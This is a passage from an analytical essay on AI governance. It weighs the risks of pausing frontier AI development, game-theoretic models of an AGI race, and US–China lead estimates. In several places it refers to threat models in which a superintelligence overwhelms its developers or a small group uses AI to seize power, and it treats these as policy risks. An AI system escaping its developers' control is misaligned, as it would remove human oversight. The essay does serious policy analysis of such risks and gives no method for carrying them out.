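Belrose also expects that a realistic pause would cover only the United States and some of its allies, so work might move elsewhere, such as to China. Illegal laboratories in the participating countries could train models on rented computers abroad, the least cautious researchers could work remotely for foreign companies, and other governments could hurry to attract investment. Companies that obeyed the rules would look for loopholes, such as building a model that stays under the legal limit on internal connections but makes better use of each one.

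Belrose would also oppose a worldwide pause, if one somehow came about, because she fears that the global authority needed to enforce it could turn into a permanent tyranny. Bostrom also warns that a strong apparatus for enforcing a pause could push the world in a totalitarian direction. These objections cover both weak and strong enforcement, but the full harms of each can't be added together, because a pause that leaks badly doesn't have an all-powerful enforcer. It is more useful to ask how much control it would take to stop the most dangerous secret work.

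Enforcing a pause might take fairly little monitoring at first, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The largest known data centre has computing power equal to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, and no illegal start-up could hide anything like that. A government might hide a smaller one, though, and better algorithms steadily lower the amount of computing power needed. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model that takes 100 times the legal limit to train today will fit under the limit in about four years. If they improve tenfold a year, it will take two. Governments would then have to lower the limit or restrict research, and either would mean monitoring many more people. In Bostrom's extreme case, a pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware, at which point it becomes impossible to enforce.

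Governments might also exempt their own armed forces from a pause. The European Union's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes. Bostrom worries that an exemption would move talent and chips into military projects, which would put more emphasis on destruction and have less public oversight and perhaps less skilled alignment work. An exemption could also help a small group use AI to seize power. A halt to commercial training would cut off some of the revenue that pays for larger models, so military AI might advance more slowly than commercial AI does now. But outsiders would have much more trouble telling how fast military AI was advancing or how well it was behaving.

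Attempts to enforce a pause abroad could lead to war. Belrose quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of a ban, who wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Bostrom adds that a country might cheat on an agreement, or wrongly accuse another of cheating. He also suggests that a pause could cause a recession, and that people who expect a poorer future may fight harder over what there is.

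Several items on Bostrom's list could happen even if the campaign for a pause failed. The campaign could draw governments' attention to AI's strategic value, radicalise some supporters, or lead companies to unite against it and sideline their safety researchers. Warnings that come too early could make people less willing to pause later. Bostrom acknowledges that a failed campaign could also do good, for example if governments spend more on safety research as a compromise. He doesn't estimate the probability of any of these effects, so the length of his list doesn't show how likely a pause is to backfire.

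### Nuclear power and drug approval

Bostrom also fears "safety theater", rules that slow useful work and add paperwork without reducing the real danger. Nuclear power is a common cautionary example. According to AI Impacts, the cost of building American reactors was falling steadily in the 1960s until increasing safety regulation drove it up sharply. Coal kills far more people than nuclear power per unit of electricity, mainly through air pollution. Where utilities burned coal because reactors had become too expensive, stricter rules may well have caused more deaths than they prevented.

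AI Impacts uses nuclear power mainly to test the idea of overhang. Some advocates of nuclear power think that more reasonable rules could cut costs tenfold, to about what they were in the 1960s, but they don't expect costs to fall at once to where they would be if the old trend had continued for sixty more years. If AI followed this pattern, a badly designed slowdown could do lasting damage to the industry without any explosive catch-up afterward.

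Belrose fears that regulation could slow AI safety research in the way that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) slows medical research. Many alignment methods also make models more capable, so a government that restricts capability research might have to approve safety experiments one by one. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines for decades, which shows how much harm such delays can do. Regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because if they approve a dangerous drug, the public can identify its victims, but it can rarely identify the people who died waiting for a good one.

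But drug regulation also prevents disasters. In the early 1960s, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. In other countries, the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The FDA could later judge drugs by comparing volunteers who were given them with volunteers who weren't. Nobody has an equally good test for whether a superintelligence would obey its developers. Bostrom thinks a rule allowing AGI only if it met safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but that regulators could struggle to define those standards precisely enough.

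The danger of useless paperwork is therefore greatest for licensing systems, which many people consider more moderate than a pause. A simple limit on the size of training runs would require fewer judgements about what counts as safe, but it could still delay many useful models that posed no danger.

### When a temporary pause does not end

AI Impacts gives several reasons why a pause might also outlast its purpose. The people who won the original ban will still be around when it is due to expire, and they will only have to defend an existing law. The industry that opposes them will have less money and influence. Investors and students may have moved to other fields, so development could stay slow even after the ban ends.

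Temporary bans do sometimes end. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called for a halt to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. A conference the next year replaced the halt with strict guidelines, some of which regulators have since relaxed. From 2014 to 2017, the US government paused funding for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. National prohibition of alcohol in the US lasted 13 years. Biologists could agree on precautions for particular DNA experiments within about a year, but AI researchers may find it much harder to agree that a superintelligence would be safe.

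Bostrom suggests that a pause could also go on indefinitely because leaders keep postponing its end. Leaders who plan to launch superintelligence in ten years might put it off when the day comes, like a swimmer who firmly intends to enter cold water but delays each time she reaches the edge. They might also be fairly young and healthy people who personally gain from waiting, and by the time they are old, others like them may be in charge. Bostrom expects competition between developers to prevent this in most cases, but not if a single international body controls the timing.

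A pause could do harm by ending suddenly or by never ending, and the number of countries that take part affects which is more likely. Belrose predicts that if only some countries pause, foreign progress will put pressure on them to restart quickly. There may then be no time for a gradual exit. If every country pauses, that pressure disappears and the pause is more likely to become permanent. Stein-Perlman notes that overhang doesn't matter if a limit is stable and nobody can evade it.

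### Pauses designed to avoid these harms

Some advocates of a pause have worked out in detail how to prevent leaks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent dangerous training by restricting access to computing power. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours a ban on superintelligence, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress until researchers can build superintelligence safely, which they say could take decades.

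The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Some models already in use took more computation to train than the upper limit allows. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones with that much compute.

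The coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and check what their owners did with them. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would use interviews, whistleblowers and other methods to look for banned research.

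Including algorithms in the pause makes the overhang much smaller. In the example with twofold chip growth, stopping all algorithmic progress would cut the two-year jump from 36-fold to fourfold. A ban that covers every country would also leave developers nowhere legal to move. But the treaty increases the other dangers. To monitor clusters as small as 16 chips, which are tiny beside a frontier data centre, inspectors would have to look far beyond the big AI companies. They could also interview researchers who have no interest in building superintelligence.

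Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty creates some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more. They also expect it to cost industry and financial markets money, end the American lead and risk exposing sensitive information. They accept this because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction intolerable. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent, or expects the treaty to last for a century, could reasonably reject it.

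Shorter pauses avoid many of these problems. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use some of its lead for extra safety work, because this needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. Such a pause also leaves little overhang. At the rates in the example, Anthropic's six-week delay would allow a jump of at most 1.4-fold. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese developers were level, their governments could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle.

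Another option is to slow progress without stopping it. Instead of a fixed ceiling on training compute that eventually disappears, Stein-Perlman recommends a limit that rises gradually or safety tests for each large run. Suppose the limit lets training compute double each year instead of growing fivefold, while algorithms still improve threefold. Developers would then reach the hypothetical danger level of 1,000 times today's effective compute in 46 months instead of 31, and researchers would have better models than today's to study throughout. The two-year pause with partial catch-up would give them only 39 months, with better models for 15 of those months.

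Limiting AI development to a slower rate still builds up an overhang if chip supplies keep growing as before. Dropping the limit after two years would allow a roughly six-fold jump, and dropping it after four years would allow a 39-fold jump. The limit also needs inspectors, and companies would lobby to raise it every year.

| Design | Sudden jump at the end | Work moving elsewhere | Enforcement needed | Risk of permanence |
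|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company pauses for a few months | Small | Rivals continue | None | Very low |
| One country halts training for years | Large if it ends suddenly | High | National inspections | Moderate |
| The United States and China suspend large runs briefly | Small | Limited by the short time | Checks on the largest data centres | Low |
| MIRI's treaty | Smaller, because it also limits research | Low if every country joins | Worldwide checks on chips and research | High |
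| A limit that rises slowly | Small at first, then larger | Depends on who joins | Continuous checks on training runs | Moderate |

A slower rate is a poor substitute for a halt if danger is very close. If a dangerous system needs only six times today's effective compute, the rising limit would delay it from about 8 months away to 12, while a two-year halt would keep it at least 24 months away if nobody cheats. People therefore have good reason to prefer the slower rate if they think several more generations of AI will be safe, but to want a halt, despite its risks, if they fear the next one.

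## The reasoning behind racing to build AGI first

A halt that every country joined would leave nobody to race against, but supporters of racing don't expect one. They think someone will build AGI whatever their own side does, and that it is safer to get there first than to let a rival do so. Their argument has four premises:

1. Someone will build AGI soon.
2. The first builder will gain a large and lasting advantage over everyone else.
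3. Our side would build AGI more safely than the rival, or use it better.
4. Hurrying raises our chance of being first by more than it raises the risk of disaster.

"Our side" usually means the United States and the rival is usually China, although AI companies reason similarly about one another. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes supporters of racing, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the growth model described earlier. In 2024 he wrote that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world would be at stake. Later that year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended acquiring AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

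A government can accept this argument out of self-interest alone if it believes that a rival with such an advantage would threaten it. To claim that racing is good for the world, it must also believe that its own victory would be much better for everyone else.

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates several claims that supporters of the race argument tend to treat as one. AI that lets one superpower dominate the world may be possible in principle, but out of reach for the US in the next few years. Even if it is within reach, other countries will react to the attempt. A country can also beat its rival in the race and still be worse off than if neither had raced.

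The fourth premise also needs care, because a percentage point of extra chance of being first isn't worth the same as a percentage point of extra risk. Being first gains a country only the difference in value between its own AGI and the rival's. Suppose a country has an even chance of being first, with a 10 percent risk of disaster whoever wins, and hurrying would raise its chance to 80 percent and the risk to 20 percent. Whether hurrying is worthwhile depends on how much the country values the rival's safe AGI. Hurrying is slightly better if it values that AGI half as much as its own, but worse if it values it 80 percent as much. The break-even point is about two-thirds.

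### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner argued that racing can still leave time for safety. As Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), he wanted the US to build a healthy lead and then "cash in" part of it by doing extra alignment work while AI was rapidly improving itself. The US would then use its strong position to negotiate an international safety regime. Under this plan, developers move fast now to gain time for safety research later, when it is likely to achieve more.

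Whether the plan reduces the danger depends on how much risk hurrying adds and how much of the lead survives. Suppose the risk falls at the invented rates from the earlier example of a pause after AGI, which were 90 percent a year for three months and 50 percent a year after that. Suppose also that hurrying would lengthen the lead from three months to nine, but raise the risk when AGI arrives from 20 percent to 25 percent.

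| | Lead when AGI arrives | Risk at that point | Risk after spending the whole lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody hurries | 3 months | 20% | 11.2% |
| The leader hurries and the rival doesn't | 9 months | 25% | 9.9% |
| Both hurry | 3 months | 25% | 14.1% |
| The leader hurries and the rival steals its model | None | 25% | 25% |

Even when everything goes to plan, six extra months reduce the final risk by little more than one percentage point, because safety work reduces risk most in its first three months. If the rival also speeds up, hurrying puts everyone in more danger.

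Theft is a realistic worry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which AI companies generally reach level two or three, and only level five would stop a determined attack by a powerful state.

The plan also relies on the same lead for both safety work and power over rivals. A country that spends its whole lead on safety lets its rival catch up, and can then no longer dominate anyone or dictate a treaty. Reserving some months for each purpose would require a much longer lead. Rendall and colleagues add that the plan assumes that China won't attack first, that Washington can then intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable consequences, and that the American government will care about safety when the time comes. They doubt that the Trump administration cares about safety.

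### Grace's games

Grace used simple games to examine when a rival's efforts are a reason to race. The first is an ordinary arms race in which two players each choose whether to build weapons. A player who builds alone loses one unit but takes ten from the other, for a net gain of nine. If both build, each loses one unit, and if neither builds, nothing changes. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by building regardless of what the other does, yet both would be better off if neither built than if both did.

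In Grace's version for AI, building destroys everything with probability d, in which case each player loses ten units. The probability is the same whether one player builds or both do. A player who builds alone can now expect 9 − 20d, and if both build, each can expect −1 − 10d. A player who passes while the other builds always loses ten units, either to the rival or to the disaster. Grace worked through the case where d is 50 percent, and the other rows follow from her rules.

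| Chance of disaster (d) | Build alone | Both build | Pass while the rival builds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | −1 | −10 | Build |
| 20% | 5 | −3 | −10 | Build |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | Do what the rival does |
| 70% | −5 | −8 | −10 | Do what the rival does |
| 95% | −10 | −10.5 | −10 | Pass |

Below 45 percent, each player builds regardless of what the other does. Between 45 and 90 percent, each does what it expects the other to do, so either both build or neither does. Above 90 percent, neither builds. Even at 20 percent, where each player's best individual choice is to race, both would gain from an enforceable agreement not to build.

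In the middle range, a player's decision depends on how much it trusts the other player. At a 50 percent chance of disaster, it should pass only if it is more than 80 percent sure that the other will pass too. At a 70 percent chance, it needs to be only 29 percent sure.

Grace invented these payoffs, so 45 percent isn't an estimate of how much danger justifies a race. The example is still useful for showing that the same two rivals, with the same ambitions, can face different situations. Racing may be each side's best choice whatever the other does, each may prefer to stop if the other stops, or building may be a bad choice whatever the other does.

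She also scores losing to a rival as exactly as bad as extinction. Suppose instead that extinction is a loss of 100 units and losing to a rival is a loss of ten. Building alone is then worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below about 8 percent, which is within the 5 to 10 percent range that the median researcher gave in the survey Grace cited. The upper limit stays at 90 percent, because passing doesn't protect a player from disaster if the rival builds anyway.

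That result favours racing, but it assumes that joining the race adds no danger. Suppose a rival working alone and unhurried would create a 5 percent risk. The expected loss from staying out is then 14.5 units. The expected loss from joining is 11 units if the race raises the risk to 10 percent, but 16 if it raises the risk to 15 percent. So even if a rival is certain to build, a country may do better to hold back if racing would make both much more careless.

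### How competition erodes precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much teams would neglect safety when competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working safely and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

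Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 0, no team minds who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

The table uses their formulas for a case where ability matters more than corner-cutting. In this case, two teams' abilities can differ by up to twice the head start a team gets by dropping all its precautions.

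| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 18.8% | 33.3% | 44.4% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's ability | 22.9% | 41.7% | 45.2% | 67.2% |

More enmity makes teams more willing to take risks, since a rival's success is worth less to them. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous too, except when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. If ability can vary four times as much as safety and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 percent to 4.0 percent.

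More surprisingly, teams can take fewer precautions when they know more about each other. A team that doesn't know any team's ability, including its own, can't tell whether cutting a precaution would win it the race, but it knows that the cut would make its own victory more dangerous. When everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader knows exactly how cautious it can be and still win. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of the second team chooses a safety level of 0.3, and a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

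In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know nothing about ability than when they know something, but it can be lower when they know every team's ability than when each knows only its own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and ability that varies only as much as safety, the risk is 42 percent when both teams' abilities are known and 56 percent when each team knows only its own.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. But the model supports one part of Aschenbrenner's case, that a team with a bigger lead can be more careful. It also suggests that making rivals less hostile could allow the leader to be more careful. Halving the enmity lets a team with the same lead take twice the precautions, up to complete safety.

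In a more recent model, from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states choose between racing to superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and pausing, which is treated as safe. If both states think losing control would be bad enough, each has a selfish reason to pause. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level, because a small cut in safety can then decide the winner. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive.

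Roussel and colleagues also find cases in which the leader wants to pause but the trailing state keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. This is a problem for anyone who plans to use a lead for safety work. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model also assumes that a pause is perfectly safe, which biases it towards pausing.

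### Turning the racers' assumptions against them

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) accepts the claim, made by supporters of racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argues that this is a strong reason not to race. A decisive advantage would have to be enough to defeat even a country with nuclear weapons. If governments understood this, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival. It might attack the data centres before the project succeeded, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of avoiding nuclear war.

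China might not attack a US AGI project if it didn't understand what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the US would have no reason to hurry. It might not attack if the project stayed secret, but energy use and supply chains would probably reveal a project of that size. Or it might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for the US to spare any time for safety. A US lead large enough to leave time for safety would therefore invite an attack.

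An American project that avoided war could still fail in other ways. An AI that could overwhelm a superpower could also overwhelm its developers if they lost control of it. They would have little time to test each new system, since such a large advantage probably requires AI to improve too quickly for other countries to keep up. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have overwhelming power over other Americans as well as the Chinese, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman think this could destroy the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to defend.

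They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. A country that builds alone gets 2, and the other gets nothing. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. Grace's game at a 50 percent chance of disaster is also a trust dilemma, but there the figure is 80 percent, so the amount of trust it takes to stop can differ widely from one trust dilemma to another.

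Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which building is rational. The US puts its own risk of losing control at 10 percent, and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the US doesn't. If the US considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it should build. But if building also brings a 15 percent chance of a ruinous war, the chance of at least one of the two disasters is 23.5 percent, and holding back is safer. Even without the risk of war, holding back is safer if inspections persuade the US that the chance of a Chinese project is below 10 percent.

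Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first model the race as its supporters see it, as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because a race makes several kinds of disaster more likely, including some that alignment can't prevent. For example, criminals or dictators could misuse an obedient AGI, or people could gradually hand over so much to obedient systems that they lost control of society. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage.

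They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true of strict dominance, but those two changes alone leave racing with the same payoff as holding back if the rival holds back, and a higher payoff if the rival races. A country that can't tell what its rival will do therefore loses nothing by racing. For restraint to be the better choice, the payoff for racing while the rival holds back has to fall below 3. It may well fall that far, since a lone racer also endangers itself, and they allow that extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory.

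Their argument about how the rival would respond is more persuasive. A country that races gives its opponents a reason to race too, and may convince them that mutual restraint is impossible. If it holds back, it can still negotiate, offer joint safety research or threaten sanctions. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they don't believe this is true of any rival.

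### What supporters of racing reply

When Grace told friends that nobody has a reason to race if the prize is death, they answered that it might not be. If a rival will build powerful AI anyway, and humanity has even a small chance of surviving it, then who controls the AI in that case could shape the whole future. Grace's game partly supports them. The 90 percent limit exists only because building uses up a unit that is worth keeping. If building uses up a tenth of a unit, which is little compared with the future of humanity, the limit rises to 99 percent.

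Grace replied that a country would do better to work on safety, which could protect everyone no matter who won. Her friends doubted that the other side would use the research, so she built a spreadsheet in which each player divides its effort between safety and speed. In her main example, misaligned AGI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival spends nothing on safety, and even if its AGI is aligned, the rival has a 5 percent chance of producing a poor outcome that the first player would avoid. The first player has a 50 percent chance of winning if it also ignores safety and no chance if it puts all its effort into safety.

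Even so, its best choice is to put everything into safety. Half of the benefit passes to the rival, which gets halfway to full safety, and that is worth more than an even chance of winning with no safety at all. This is a good answer to people who assume that a reckless rival always justifies racing, but it relies heavily on the rival receiving that half. If secrecy or distrust kept the rival from using any of the research, a player that gave up the race would have protected nobody.

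Supporters of racing also say that the rival has worse values. Grace suggested that any humans who commanded a vast intelligence would have a similar chance of creating a good world. Her friends thought the other side might be more foolish and might permanently impose a badly thought-out version of what it wants now.

Scott Alexander sides with Grace in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He argues that Xi Jinping put Uighurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against the owner of a superintelligence. He thinks any leader who isn't a sadist would let people live as they liked, since there would be so much wealth to share. That seems too optimistic, because a ruler with no revolt to fear also has no need to make concessions, and many rulers have mistreated people who posed no threat to them. But this objection is a reason to keep any one ruler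 from controlling superintelligence, which an American victory wouldn't guarantee either.

The claim that one's own side would be more careful is harder to judge, because each side can believe it. In a 2023 article for Time, Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully. But one person thinks that although sprinting might break the ice, Bob might sprint anyway, and that he could sprint more carefully than Bob. If Bob reasons the same way, they both sprint.

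The strongest reply may be that nobody can check whether a rival has stopped. How much this matters depends on how sure a country needs to be that its rival will cooperate. If an 11 percent chance is enough, rough intelligence about the rival will do, but if the country needs 80 percent, even good inspectors may not give enough assurance. Katzke and Futerman are fairly hopeful about inspections, for the same reason they doubt that anyone could keep a superintelligence project secret. Rendall and colleagues warn that inspections will get harder as better algorithms reduce the hardware that superintelligence needs.

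Countries could also restrain each other by threats. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, under which each power would sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence. This needs no treaty and could slow everyone down. But as AI projects became better defended, cyberattacks might stop working, leaving missiles as the only threat. A country could also bomb a data centre because it had misjudged what was inside. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the approach deserves study but would probably gain only some time.

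### Does the first builder stay ahead?

Alexander tests the idea of a lasting advantage by asking who won earlier technological races. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but the balance of power between countries hardly changed, and every developed country now has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford built successful car companies, but Toyota became just as important. British and American pioneers developed the computer, but chip manufacturing is now centred in Taiwan.

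Nuclear weapons are his main exception, because a country either has them or it doesn't. A country that falls behind on stealth bombers still has bombers, just slightly worse ones. He thinks AI is mostly like the bombers, since a country two years behind would still have AI, though not as good.

Even the atomic bomb gave only a temporary advantage. For four years the US was the only country that had it, and it didn't use that time to stop the Soviet Union from building one. Mateusz adds that the US failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq against much weaker opponents. Those wars are weak evidence about AGI, which would be far more advanced than any technology armies had then, but they show that an army can win battles and still fail to control a country.

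A lead matters more if AI starts to improve itself very quickly. At today's speed, a country six months ahead has six months' more progress than its rival. If progress became ten times faster for both, the same lead would be worth five years of progress at today's speed. Alexander was sceptical of sudden leaps when he wrote, because computing power often limited progress. The feedback is easier to see now that METR estimates AI has nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, though that is far from an overnight leap.

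In a very fast takeoff, however, developers would have no time to correct one system before it became a much more powerful one. Alexander says that everyone he knows who expects such a leap also expects it to end in disaster. He complains that many people contradict themselves by dismissing alignment on the grounds that AI is just another technology, then rejecting any delay on the grounds that the country that wins the AI race will rule the world.

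Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a possibility between these extremes. Suppose AI advances through 30 levels. An army with level 30 AI might easily defeat one with level 15, but not one with level 29. A lasting advantage would then require a very long lead, and rivals have several ways to shorten it. They can copy published ideas, steal a model, or train their own by distilling the leader's. Catching up may also take fewer resources than advancing the frontier, because each new gain there needs more computing power than the last.

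A temporary lead in AI can be worth having. Two years of better drones and cyberweapons could decide a war over Taiwan, and a government has good reason to care about that. But this is an ordinary military advantage, of the kind countries have always sought. It can justify spending a lot of money on AI and keeping up with rivals, but not taking a substantial risk of extinction. Taking that risk only makes sense to someone who thinks the loser will be permanently at the winner's mercy.

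### Mistaken beliefs about a rival

People who believe they are in a race also have to judge how far along the other side is, and governments have made serious mistakes about this. The US began work on an atomic bomb largely because physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would get one first. By 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and the German project stayed small. In late 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little it had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that the Germans had given up. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the US tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

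The physicists had reason to start work on an atomic bomb. In 1939 they could not know what Germany would do, and a Nazi bomb would have been a catastrophe. But the project had gained so much momentum that it continued after its original purpose was gone.

The Manhattan Project also helped to create the next rival. Mateusz says that the project and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led the Soviet Union to develop nuclear weapons. Soviet scientists had already begun a small programme during the war, after spies reported on British and American work, and Stalin greatly expanded it after Hiroshima. The Americans, who had earlier overestimated Germany, underestimated the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in 1949, several years before American intelligence thought most likely.

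After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, some American forecasters wrongly predicted that it would have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election. By September 1961, American analysts had satellite photographs of Soviet missile sites, and they cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The US was ahead, but it still went on to build a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

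This history seems to conflict with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another. But the teams in their model know the true range of abilities and judge their chances without bias, whereas American officials who lacked information about Soviet missiles tended to assume the worst, and photographs proved them wrong. Better information can therefore make a race safer when people exaggerate a rival's strength, but more dangerous when they learn that the two sides are nearly level.

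Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now, but warn that it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

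## Whether a US slowdown would hand the lead to China

American officials keep warning that a slowdown would hand the lead to China. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, has put the American lead at just six to nine months and said that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, quotes him in an article arguing that China couldn't keep up without American help. If Sacks is right about the gap and China kept going, a one-year American halt could put an authoritarian government in the lead.

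### The case for keeping the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected AI to take over AI research and produce decades of military progress in a few years. He compared the likely result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a large technological lead destroyed Iraq's army and lost very few soldiers. He also warned that a dictator with superintelligence could police his people with machines that would never join a coup. Aschenbrenner thought China could still win, because it could build power stations faster than the US and steal American companies' models and methods.

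By 2026 senior figures in Washington were making much the same argument. After Amodei called for slower frontier development in September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the US would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the companies should answer for what they build, but that the US had to stay ahead. Both remarks come from Reuters reports relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026). Bessent said on another occasion that if China led, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted by Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*.

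Amodei accepts much of this. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without giving up the US lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asks the US to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its chip export controls. The September essay calls for stricter chip controls, a crackdown on Chinese companies' distillation of American models, and tighter security. It also describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

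The New Indian Express complains that Amodei wants the US to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. These aims are compatible only if the US can slow China more than it slows itself, which depends on how much China relies on American chips and models. Amodei told CBS that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. Leavy (2026) says in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that Trump's instinct is right.

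These people fear that China will gain military dominance, or that authoritarian rule will spread and become permanent. In a paper about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic describes a world in which authoritarian governments set the rules for AI and the best models automate repression. For an American slowdown to have these results, China would have to keep advancing, overtake the US, and stay far enough ahead for long enough to turn better models into power that other countries can't resist. Its government would then have to use that power to dominate them. Repression inside China doesn't require a lead, since a government can watch its citizens with models that are seven months out of date.

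Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but in *The Race to What?* (2026) he considers the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination when factories, energy, alliances and engineers also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, the US might not be able to control it either. His questions weaken the claim that every month counts, because domination would seem to need a lead far longer than a month. They are a weaker answer to someone who expects AI to improve itself so quickly that small leads grow.

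### How far behind China is

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI figures cited by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at six and a half months, based on dozens of tests. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed frontier models by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, NDTV reports.

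Sputnik's article also cites the Stanford AI Index, in which the best American and Chinese models are only 2.7 percent apart in performance. A difference in scores can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the scores are rising, so the two countries may not be as close as that figure makes them sound.

The estimates in months all measure how long ago the American frontier was where China is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, the time China will need to reach today's frontier. That gap matters more to a decision about slowing down, but estimating it requires guesses about chips, talent and how much AI speeds up research. The measured gap can also change suddenly with a single release, because new models appear only every few weeks or months.

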